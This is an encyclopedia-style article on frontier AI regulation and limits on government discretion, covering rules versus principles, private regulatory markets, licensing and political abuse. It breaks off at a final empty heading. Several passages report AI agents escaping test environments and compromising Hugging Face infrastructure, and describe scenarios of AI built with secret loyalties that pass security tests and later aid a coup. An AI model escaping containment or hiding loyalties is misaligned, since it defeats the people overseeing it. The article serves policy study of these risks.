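# Institutional designs for frontier AI regulation that limit government discretion

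## What government discretion means in AI regulation

Lawyers say an official has discretion when the law leaves several outcomes open, including doing nothing. Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI systems. Nearly all of them give somebody the power to demand information from the companies that build these systems, to inspect or fine those companies, or to keep a system off the market. Officials can misuse such powers, and the stronger the power, the more its misuse would matter. Since 2019, scholars and legislators have therefore proposed institutional designs that try to keep the protection while narrowing officials' discretion.

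### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, as Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were in the summer of 2026. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) places the frontier at or slightly beyond the current state of the art, so it moves as models improve. Legislatures find a moving definition hard to enforce, so several laws instead define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including those used in later fine-tuning. The statute calls anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, a frontier developer (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). Developers whose corporate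 group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have heavier duties, including publishing and following a frontier AI framework, a written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

The revenue test shifts the law's target from the model toward the company. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends going further in that direction. It argues that US law has centuries of experience regulating corporations, while rules aimed at models or particular uses may miss what is distinctive about frontier development.

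SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to property damage above $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. The numerical thresholds are political choices, and an earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including a federal agency's lawful use of a frontier model, regardless of how much harm results.

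### The legal tools

Legislatures rarely supervise an industry themselves. They delegate part of the work by statute to an agency, a permanent public body with its own staff, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency may require a license, which is permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. If developers need a license to build or release a model, the system is called prior approval. A standard is the benchmark that separates adequate from inadequate conduct, and an audit is an independent examination of a developer's models, records and practices against that standard.

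*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts enforcement by timing. Licenses and compulsory insurance apply before anyone breaks a requirement, while fines and tort liability (the duty, imposed by a court when a victim sues, to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed) apply afterwards. Discretion matters most before a violation, because an official who refuses a license stops a model that has not yet hurt anyone, based on a forecast of harm.

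Judicial review is a court's power to examine a government decision and set it aside. Judges commonly ask whether the agency had the authority it used, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons, not whether they would have made the same choice. Constitutional rights can also limit the agency. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a licensing scheme for models under US law and conclude that the constitutional protection of speech may cover some algorithms or outputs but does not rule out regulation.

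### One release under three kinds of law

Suppose a fictional company, Halden, has trained a model called H4 with 3 × 10^26 operations and wants to release it on March 1. In tests, H4 gives useful answers to 6 percent of questions about making dangerous pathogens. It is also unusually good at breaking into computer networks. Halden has spent the winter building filters against both uses. During that time, its chief executive has often criticized the president on television.

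A statute with a fixed rule might let a developer release a frontier model if it scores below 10 percent on that pathogen test. H4 scored 6 percent, so even an official who worries about hacking or dislikes the chief executive must allow its release. Halden knew in February, as soon as it ran the test, that it could release H4. But the people who drafted the rule had not thought about network intrusion, so the law does not address what may be H4's most dangerous ability.

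A broad principle would instead require developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse. Halden would decide what reasonable care involves and release H4 with its filters, and a regulator would then judge whether the filters were good enough. This principle would cover hacking, which the rule did not. But two honest inspectors could disagree about the same test results, and Halden cannot know in February which of them it would get. An inspector who found against Halden would still have to justify the finding in terms of care and catastrophic misuse, and Halden could dispute that justification in court.

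The last version gives a cabinet secretary unrestricted power. Nobody may release a frontier model without the secretary's permission, and the statute doesn't say when the secretary must grant or refuse it. The secretary may refuse H4 because of the hacking, which could be wise, or because of the television interviews, and Halden receives the same one-line letter either way. A court has little to review, since the law contains no test that the secretary could have failed.

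Legal writers usually illustrate the contrast between rules and principles with driving. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a principle. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while the content of a principle is decided afterwards by whoever applies it to a case. (Kaplow, like many lawyers, uses "standard" for what Schuett and colleagues call a principle. In AI policy, the word more often means any benchmark for compliance, precise or vague.) Schuett and colleagues treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, with rules giving the regulator limited discretion and principles giving it a good deal. A principle also leaves choices to the company, which interprets it first. Even a rule involves judgment,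 because someone has to decide where to set the limit.

### A danger on each side

If no law had applied, Halden alone would have decided what to do with H4. Schuett and colleagues argue against leaving such decisions to developers alone, because market pressure pushes developers to spend too little on safety, and the cost of an accident would fall on outsiders and might exceed what the developer could pay in compensation. They also think democratic governments should have a say in a technology likely to change society this much. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) add reasons specific to the technology: dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and capabilities spread. They regard industry self-regulation as an important first step but think government intervention is also needed.

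In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. In one failure that July, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Security Institute is a government body, so its failure is some reason not to assume that AI is safe under government control.

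The opposite danger is a state that decides who may build or use the most powerful systems. The newsletter Nonzero warns that a president's discretion over licenses could eventually become an unprecedented and easily abused power. It wants AI controlled without giving undue power to anyone, including presidents and big AI companies. Power can concentrate this way even without a would-be autocrat. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the US government scrambled to limit access to frontier models in 2026 without malice and often half-reversed its moves, but it tended to keep some of the new control.

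These dangers are hard to address separately. A government that can stop a reckless company on short notice can stop an unpopular one just as quickly, and most ways of delaying action against the unpopular company also delay action against the reckless one.

### Arguments for and against discretion

In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that undefined presidential powers hold "both practical advantages and grave dangers". The Civitas Institute cites this passage in arguing against presidential vetting of AI models. People who disagree about discretion in AI regulation mostly disagree about how large the advantages are compared with the dangers.

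The main practical advantage of discretion is that officials can respond to things the drafters of a law did not foresee. Computation thresholds show how quickly a precise rule can become ineffective. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and that adjustments after training can change what a model does while using too little computation to cross the threshold. De Mooy concludes that a threshold works as a screen for deciding which models to examine, not as a definition of risk. Someone also has to keep the threshold up to date. The earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general revise the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the enacted law, the state's Department of Technology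 only recommends changes, once a year, and the legislature decides. The draft's method would have been faster, but it would also have let an official widen the law's reach without a vote.

Schuett and colleagues would accept considerable discretion for now. They recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, supervise closely how developers apply them, build up expertise and move toward rules as knowledge improves. They argue that adopting detailed rules too early encourages companies to tick boxes. Their stated assumptions are that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They concede that anyone who rejects these assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules. They do not list the assumption that critics of discretion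 attack, which is that the regulator will act in good faith.

Emergencies are the hardest case for fixed rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, revised June 2026) describes three options. A state can keep its ordinary safeguards in force, on the view that they were designed for crises. It can tolerate flexible action with little legal constraint. Or it can write special emergency rules in advance, as many countries had done for public health before the COVID-19 pandemic. Advance rules are predictable, but there is a risk that the looser regime will spread into normal times.

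Objections to government discretion are older than regulatory agencies. In 1689, John Locke objected to rule by "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", mainly because people cannot plan around a will they cannot know in advance. *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026) described the US government's restriction of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 as the same problem of constraining arbitrary power. De Mooy notes that the uncertainty extended to every hospital, bank or university that had built on those models and found that the government could cut off a supplier without warning.

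Critics say government discretion makes regulation unpredictable and, more seriously, open to abuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that officials who vet models will punish companies that are out of political favor, and that the industry will in time capture its regulator. Against some other critics of discretion, it also argued that informal pressure, with no published criteria and no appeal, can be worse than a formal licensing agency, which at least has procedures and a mandate from Congress. Officials can also abuse discretion by not acting. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* observes that where whistleblower protection depends on federal enforcement, an unfriendly administration can stall investigations or decline to pursue cases.

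Critics and defenders of government discretion both tend to overstate how much is known about how often it leads to injustice. Kenneth Culp Davis, a scholar of administrative law, argued in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that the worst injustice occurs where rules and principles give officials little guidance and emotion or political favoritism influences their decisions instead. Reiss (1970), a sociologist who reviewed the book, replied that Davis had offered opinion in place of evidence, with no studies comparing decisions before and after a change in the rules. Reiss also suspected that rules create arbitrary choices of their own, and observed that regulatory commissions have a history of being co-opted whatever their formal procedures. There is even less evidence about frontier AI. The US restrictions of 2026 show that political punishment and sudden reversals are real possibilities,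 but a few months in one country cannot establish how a permanent agency would behave.

An essay in Law & Liberty combines the two sets of arguments. It argues that a detailed safety code for AI research would soon be out of date, while a vague standard would give regulators enormous discretion and scare off investment, and it concludes that governments should rely on existing law. Davis's work suggests an alternative. He proposed removing only unnecessary discretion, then confining the rest with rules, structuring it through openness, and checking it through supervision and review, each to an "optimum degree" for the power in question. Reiss fairly objected that Davis never explained how to find the optimum, a problem that anyone designing a regulator for frontier AI still faces.

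### Five questions for comparing designs

Narayanan and colleagues compare AI governance proposals by asking why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. They leave out timing, because the proposals rarely discuss its sequence. Locating discretion calls for narrower questions, and for close attention to time:

1. Who writes the standard? It may be a legislature, an agency, an industry body or a private firm, and whoever writes it exercises the judgment that a precise rule takes away from everyone else.
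2. Who judges compliance? A legislature can write a strict standard and still lose control of it if the judge of compliance is lenient, biased or dependent on the company.
3. What can the authority block or punish? A fine for a false safety report reaches much less far than a ban on releasing a model, and a ban on training one reaches further again.
4. How long does a restriction last? De Mooy would set a maximum period for reviewing a model before release, after which the developer may go ahead unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its basis.
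5. Who can overturn it? The answer may be a court, the legislature or another agency. An appeal is worth little without written reasons, since a developer cannot contest a decision that it does not understand.

The secretary writes the standard for H4, if there is one, and judges whether H4 meets it. The secretary can also block any release for any length of time, and in practice nobody can overturn the refusal. A legislature could change one of these features without changing the others. If it limited refusals to sixty days, the secretary could still refuse out of spite, but Halden could wait it out. If it required written reasons, a refusal might last as long as before, but a judge could examine the reasons for it.

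## Competing private regulators: the regulatory markets proposal, 2019 to 2023

A regulatory market would move the decision about H4 from the secretary to a private firm that Halden hires. Clark and Hadfield (2020) proposed such markets in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint first released in December 2019, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, at the University of Toronto. They worried less that officials would abuse their power than that they would fall behind the industry. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Clark and Hadfield wanted private money and engineers to go into inventing ways to regulate AI, as they already went into building it, and the limits on government discretion were largely a by-product of that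 aim.

### How the market would work

The government first sets outcomes, which may be numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Companies and nonprofits then develop methods of achieving these outcomes and apply for licenses as private regulators. To get a license, they must show that their methods work. The government licenses several regulators in each field. Every company that builds or uses the AI in question must buy oversight from one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later.

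The contract and a government authorization together allow the private regulator to impose requirements on its client, demand audits, collect fines and revoke permission to operate. It can also regulate through software. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might use machine learning to find dangerous behavior in data from the vehicles, then modify the cars' algorithms itself.

The government mostly audits the regulators. It might trace accidents back to the regulator responsible for the cars involved, or have hackers attack systems that a regulator had approved. A regulator that fails to achieve the required outcomes can lose its license, or keep it only under conditions. In principle, regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, since all of them must achieve the same outcomes to stay in business. Clark and Hadfield would protect this competition with antitrust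 law, caps on market share and rules that make it easy for companies to switch regulators. They insist that this is not self-regulation, because the government sets the goals and the regulators must be independent of the companies they oversee.

### The drone example

Clark and Hadfield applied the idea to one narrow risk, which is that a very small, carefully chosen change to an image can make an image-recognition model fail badly. In a well-known demonstration, such a change made a model that had correctly labeled a picture as a panda almost certain that it showed a gibbon. Commercial drones that rely on such models have the same weakness.

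In the example, a national or city agency sets the required outcome, such as how often attacks on drones in service may succeed. Companies that sell drones, fly them or supply their models would have to hire a licensed regulator. If Los Angeles licensed Regulator A, San Francisco licensed Regulator B and each city accepted the other's license, a delivery company could hire either regulator and fly in both cities.

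The regulator might keep a set of attacks that it never shows its clients, and test each model against them before the drones fly. It might also help with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. This training was expensive and could make drones worse at their ordinary work. A regulator that found a cheaper method, or one that reduced performance less, would win clients, as long as their drones still met the agency's limit. The regulator might have to hand over its test sets and results for any client that left, which would make leaving easier.

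Setting up this system would take a statute that creates the overseer, sets the outcomes or lets the overseer set them, requires drone companies to buy oversight, and probably displaces other rules on the same risk. Clark and Hadfield leaned toward a new overseer instead of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose record they distrusted. They also thought a consortium of drone companies could start the system voluntarily and hand it to a public agency later.

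### What government gives up and what it keeps

The private regulator writes the detailed requirements and judges whether each company meets them, so government officials don't decide whether an individual model complies. If Halden's regulator passes H4, Halden doesn't also need the secretary's permission. Clark and Hadfield also expected companies to share data more readily with a private firm, under contract, than with a government that might misuse it.

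The government still chooses the outcomes, decides which firms may regulate and judges whether they have achieved them, with as much discretion as the statute allows. A secretary with a grudge against Halden could go after the license of Halden's regulator. But that would also hurt the regulator's other clients, and it might not work because Halden could switch to another regulator. Halden has less protection if its regulator has few other clients or if there are few other regulators. Clark and Hadfield do not say how long a suspension could last or what appeal a regulator or its clients would have.

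A legislature could also take back the authority it delegated. Clark and Hadfield warn that after a notorious accident, legislators may start dictating methods as well as outcomes. Companies that expect this have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator.

### From drones to biological weapons

A 2023 rewrite based its case on two failings of existing policy, and Hadfield and Clark (2026) kept that argument in the law journal version, *Regulatory Markets*. The first failing, a technical deficit, is that legislatures and agencies cannot quickly turn aims such as fairness or robustness into requirements that an engineer can test. The second, a democratic deficit, is that governments leave the details to industry standards bodies, which end up making political choices without answering to voters. Under one international standard, a business sets objectives such as fairness for its AI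 systems but also decides what fairness means in technical terms. Reading such standards also costs money, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them. The 2019 preprint had touched on both problems but put more weight on speed and investment.

The 2026 article, which Clark wrote while at Anthropic, also replaces the drones with frontier models. Its worked example is the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date after which every frontier developer must pay a licensed company for red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help out of a model. An expert group would grant licenses based on whether a company's testing justifies high confidence that determined attackers could not use the model to get better at producing certain toxins. The group would also define "high confidence", revisiting the definition often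 at first, and the criteria would become more precise with experience.

Biological attacks are a harder case for the proposal than attacks on drones. An agency can tolerate a few successful attacks on drones and count them while it learns. It cannot wait for biological attacks to happen, so the expert group has to judge the quality of the testing instead of counting attacks. Schuett and colleagues would probably approve of starting with a broad principle here, because the risk is poorly understood. But the principle gives the expert group wide discretion over who may regulate, so the design no longer fully fixes outcomes in advance, as it was supposed to.

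Hadfield and Clark discuss the proposal's drawbacks more openly in the later article. They say that governments would still need their own technical experts, that an extra layer of regulators could make the system more opaque and easier to exploit, and that no market can make up for a government's unwillingness to regulate.

### Competition in leniency

A company that chooses and pays its regulator may prefer a lenient one. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this objection to more recent plans for private certification, including California's SB 813 of 2025. Clark and Hadfield had raised it themselves in 2019, warning that private regulators might win AI companies' business by helping them cheat on the government's goals.

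Clark and Hadfield reply that a lenient regulator will miss its required outcomes and lose its license. They add that regulators would have an incentive to expose competitors who cheat, and that a government might find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. This argument depends on the government measuring outcomes well and acting on what it finds. Clark and Hadfield accept this, and their case studies show how badly things go when a government doesn't do so.

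Credit rating agencies are the most worrying precedent. In 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission tied the capital that brokers must hold to ratings from a few approved agencies, without supervising those agencies directly. In the same decade the agencies began charging bond issuers instead of the investors who relied on the ratings. Orange County had the highest possible rating a few months before it filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and in 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell very quickly from the top grade to junk. A 2006 statute gave the commission more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings. By then so many laws and contracts depended on ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval had little credibility. Clark and Hadfield also cite research showing that Standard & Poor's recovered from damage to its reputation by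 rating more optimistically than its competitors.

Before the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, the FAA had for years let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Government investigators reported in 2015 that one FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 such employees, had reviewed the work of nine in a year. Independent private regulators would have removed one conflict of interest, since Boeing would no longer have managed the people checking its aircraft, but they would not have given the FAA more inspectors to oversee that work.

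Two other cases are more encouraging, though neither provides much evidence about safety. Five countries accept audits of medical-device makers by approved private firms, and government staff check the auditors' work. The number of manufacturers taking part rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, which shows that such a market can grow quickly. England and Wales have had competing regulators of lawyers since a 2007 statute. Most of them are tied to a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, so a lawyer would have to retrain to switch regulators. Clark and Hadfield found little innovation there and blamed the lack of real competition.

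The reply to the leniency objection works better for drones than for frontier models. Clark and Hadfield concede that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators, and there have never been many more frontier developers than that. The proposal also promised to reduce the government's supervisory work, but a government overseeing five regulators for five developers would have as many organizations to supervise as if it oversaw the developers directly. If there were only two regulators, revoking one's license might leave a leading developer with only one regulator to choose from, so the government would hesitate to revoke it, as it did with the rating agencies.

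### A test with game theory

Whether private regulators stay careful depends partly on how they are paid. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread when players copy whoever is doing well. The game has 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies, and a government that is not a player sets the payments.

Each regulator first decides whether to be careful, which means investing in good tools and staff at a cost of one unit of profit. In the main runs, a careful regulator has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless one catches none. The companies see which kind of regulator they face and then race each other for a large prize. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. If its regulator catches it, it is slowed to half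 the speed of a safe company. Companies can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when their regulator is careful. The most important cases fall in the "dilemma zone", where society would be better off if companies were safe but the race rewards skipping safety work.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A bounty rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, and the government takes it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the paper's formulas give these net earnings for a regulator:

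| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator | Bounty: careless regulator | Vigilant: careful regulator | Vigilant: careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row decides the result. Under bounties, a careful regulator frightens its clients into behaving, catches nobody and earns nothing for its trouble. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies go back to cutting corners. Under vigilant payments the careful regulator keeps its money and the careless one loses it. For this to work, the payment *g* must satisfy

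*g* > (*r*ₗ − *r*ₕ) / (1 − *p*ₗ²)

where *r*ₗ and *r*ₕ are the profits of careless and careful regulators before any payment, and *p*ₗ is the careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here that chance is zero, so the payment only has to exceed the profit gap of one unit.

The other rows show where vigilant payments fall short. When companies are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns more than a careful one, so standards can slip until unsafe behavior returns. When companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does, careful regulators lose money and give up. Vigilance lasts only if companies can see it and it is strong enough to change what they do. The government must also be able to discover missed failures on its own. The journal version, *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024), adds that the benefit is weaker with 10 AI companies, a number closer to the real frontier,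 than with 50. It also finds that paying even a fifth of the money as bounties destabilizes the system.

Both versions compare the market with a government regulator that has the same 60 percent detection rate. The government regulator reduces risk more and deters all unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone. The researchers still favor the market because their government regulator keeps slowing companies down when the risk is too low to justify it, while private regulators stop investing. That advantage depends heavily on the assumption that a government regulator never relaxes. It also matters least for catastrophic risk. The researchers' main argument against the government regulator is overregulation, which they say stops being an important concern once a disaster would do enough harm to outsiders.

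The model cannot settle the objection about leniency. Its numbers are illustrative, and Bova et al. acknowledge that it leaves out both what drives competition between regulators and the possibility that companies capture them. Companies in the model cannot seek out a lenient regulator or reward one for a favorable verdict. Leniency enters only as one reason for assuming that careful regulators earn less. The government in the model is also honest and takes money back only from regulators that missed something, so the results do not show whether a regulatory market would protect Halden from a secretary who had seen its chief executive on television.

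## Government licensing and the first objections, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 a US Senate subcommittee considered having a government agency decide who may build or release the most capable models, a simpler idea than a market of private regulators. On May 16, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the senators that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw licenses from developers that broke safety standards. Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing shows that others readily supported the idea. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, compared it to the licensing of nuclear power plants. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs, in which a developer must argue that the benefits outweigh the harms. Of the three witnesses, only Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed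 a new agency. She wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI.

Altman's version might have left officials less discretion than the word "license" suggests. He wanted specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and outside experts to confirm the results. If Congress wrote those tests into a statute, the license would work like the fixed rule for H4. But in his written evidence, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) left the standards to a process in which many interested parties would update them regularly. He asked the government only to consider "licensing or registration", and under registration officials merely learn that a model exists. He also told the senators that he wanted licenses for later systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual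 work as well as people can, and not for the models of 2023.

### Licenses to release and licenses to build

*Frontier AI Regulation* developed the idea of licensing in July 2023. Its listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Gillian Hadfield, though they did not necessarily endorse every claim. Anderljung and colleagues treated licensing as the strictest of several options, which included voluntary certification and an authority that fines developers for breaking standards. They thought licensing was justified only where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other measures looked inadequate.

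A license to release a model would work much like drug approval. The developer would show that it had met safety standards and would keep the license as long as it continued to meet them. The standards would include tests for dangerous capabilities, scrutiny by outside experts and release conditions that depend on the risk. A model with both safe and dangerous uses might be released with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on fine-tuning. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with "sufficiently high confidence", it should not release the model.

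Halden would argue that its filters qualify H4 for release with safeguards. An official could answer that the filters do not provide sufficiently high confidence, and H4 would stay unreleased. Anderljung and colleagues set no numerical threshold for that confidence, so the official would have the most discretion on the point that matters most to Halden.

Developers would need a license before training a model. The license might require them to protect the model against theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks of each training run in advance. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing to start this early because models can be stolen before release and because developers use them internally. They found precedents in the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights and in the rules for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens. But an official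 who refuses permission to train has even less evidence than one who refuses a release, since there is no finished model to test.

### The case for a public licensor

Fines and lawsuits come after the harm, and some decisions about a frontier model are irreversible. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Once weights have spread this way, nobody can recall them. If a model could teach a novice to make a pathogen, the state would have to act before its weights were released or leaked.

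Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about its model. A licensing agency can wait for the company to make its case, whereas an agency that has to prove a model dangerous must first find the danger, usually with fewer engineers and less access than the company has. The threat of losing a license may also worry a company that could easily afford a fine, as Graham pointed out to Altman, who agreed.

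There is also a democratic argument for a public agency, which answers to voters, at least indirectly, and does not need the developer's business as a private regulator would. Bova and colleagues' game offers some support, since the government regulator reduced risk more than the private market did, although they assumed that the government regulator never became careless.

Licensing depends on the agency being able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Anderljung and colleagues described the tests of 2023 as early work that lacked many desirable features, including objectivity, by which they meant relying as little as possible on the evaluator's judgment or discretion. A licensing agency founded that year would have had a great deal of power but poor tests for deciding when to use it.

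### Capture by incumbents

A company that asks for a regulator to oversee it invites suspicion. When Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules he had proposed, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend others.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected to licensing in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published in the same month as *Frontier AI Regulation*, which thanked him for his feedback. He argued that newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the ones incumbents already had. He also argued that an undemocratic board would have the final say and could become the most powerful group in the world.

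Compliance costs are probably the weaker part of this objection. Howard himself put the price of training a frontier model at about $100 million, and a company that can raise that much can usually pay for safety tests. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested subsidies for smaller developers. Delay is a bigger problem for newcomers, because an incumbent can sell other products while it waits for a decision.

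The agency's dependence on industry expertise is harder to fix. The people who build frontier models know much about them that no one else does, and an agency that relies on those people may come to share their view of what is reasonable. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated, rotation of staff, and advice from independent experts. These measures make favoritism less likely, but the agency would still need to hire engineers whom the companies can pay more.

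Not all incumbents wanted a licensing agency: IBM opposed one, and Altman seemed to lose his enthusiasm. In May 2025 he told the Senate that he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his testimony two years earlier. If OpenAI had expected to control the agency, it would have had a reason to keep asking for one, though a company can also capture an agency that it never wanted.

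### Concentration of access

Howard worried even more about who would have access to the models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. A regulator that insists on safe models will therefore push developers to keep the full model to themselves and sell a restricted service. People inside the company can still use and modify the full model and build better ones with it, so their advantage grows. Others will steal the weights, train their own model, or seek powerful jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. Howard thought the difference in power could eventually destroy society. He preferred to encourage open models, regulate high-risk uses, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure.

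Some of this concentration happens without licensing. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft, though no licensing law required it to limit access. But a licensing law could stop a competitor from building an equally good model and giving it away, which would make the effect of a company's commercial choice to restrict its weights much harder to undo.

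Howard's alternative of regulating use could miss harms that occur during development. He argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do nothing until someone uses them, but developers use their models before they sell them. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and compromised Hugging Face, no customer had misused anything, and a law aimed at high-risk applications might not have applied.

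Howard's case for openness depends on whether widely available models help defenders more than attackers, which Anderljung and colleagues listed as an open question. Howard cited cybersecurity, where many people looking for flaws can make everyone safer. The argument is weaker for biology, because a vaccine takes much longer to distribute than a software patch. Howard suggested making laboratory equipment harder to misuse. Anderljung and colleagues wanted companies that synthesize DNA to screen for dangerous sequences, which a government could require without creating a licensor.

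Howard also doubted that anyone could enforce a license, because volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model, and stopping them would require surveillance of personal computers. Anderljung and colleagues accepted part of this. Their scheme relied on frontier training staying expensive, and they said that if millions of people could afford it, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use.

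### Political abuse

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that regulation is meant to move power from companies to governments that answer to the public, but they themselves warned that a power to hold back frontier models has "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. They asked where to put the authority, which checks it needs and how little power it could work with, but did not answer these questions.

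The terms of a license determine how easily the secretary could abuse it. Under a fixed list of published tests, a secretary with a grudge would have to falsify a result or openly break the law to refuse H4, and Halden could challenge either in court. If the statute instead requires sufficiently high confidence, the secretary can justify a refusal with a plausible paragraph about hacking, and a judge may well defer to it. Delay is easier still, because the agency can always ask for one more test. The secretary may not have to do anything, since a chief executive who needs a license every few months might stop giving interviews for fear of causing offense.

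Anderljung and colleagues feared that the regulator would keep expanding its list of dangerous capabilities, so they suggested that a legislature could specify the factors the regulator must consider, such as the probability and scale of harm. They admitted that estimating these factors would be very difficult and contentious. Specifying them would also not stop an official from applying a sensible list unfairly.

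The danger remains without a licensor, since the US executive restricted models in 2026 with no licensing law. A licensing statute can require deadlines, written reasons and appeals where officials might otherwise improvise. But improvised restrictions are unusual and attract attention, while a licensing agency routinely makes every developer ask for permission. This seems a good reason to be strict about the terms of a license, but a weaker one to reject licensing altogether.

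### Coups with the help of AI

Ordinary political abuse leaves other checks in place. Halden can sue, journalists can investigate and voters can elect another president. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argued that control over very capable AI could help a leader escape those checks. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. A leader with AI systems that do the same work would no longer need their cooperation.

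Such a leader might openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person. The head of an AI company might instead build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A few people in a company or government could also keep to themselves the models best at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use them to gain power until a coup becomes possible.

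A licensor could help someone get exclusive access to these systems, even though it would not command any of them itself. It could license one friendly company and refuse its competitors, or keep a model from the public while the government uses it. It could also demand a favor in exchange for a license, such as supplying a version of H4 that obeys the president's office without the usual refusals.

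The danger of secret loyalties, however, is a reason to supervise companies more. Outsiders cannot discover whom Halden's H4 obeys if they are not allowed to inspect it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended more government oversight of frontier AI projects, as well as limits on government. They said developers should make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several groups so that no single group has exclusive access. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy it for critical systems from several independent suppliers. By this reasoning, a licensing system that left only one developer in business would be dangerous even if officials had refused every other licence honestly.

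This argument concerns future systems and assumes AI that can replace most of the people a government depends on. It deserves weight mainly because a successful coup may leave no independent court to reverse it, whereas a court can overturn an unfair license refusal.

### Broad principles first, rules later

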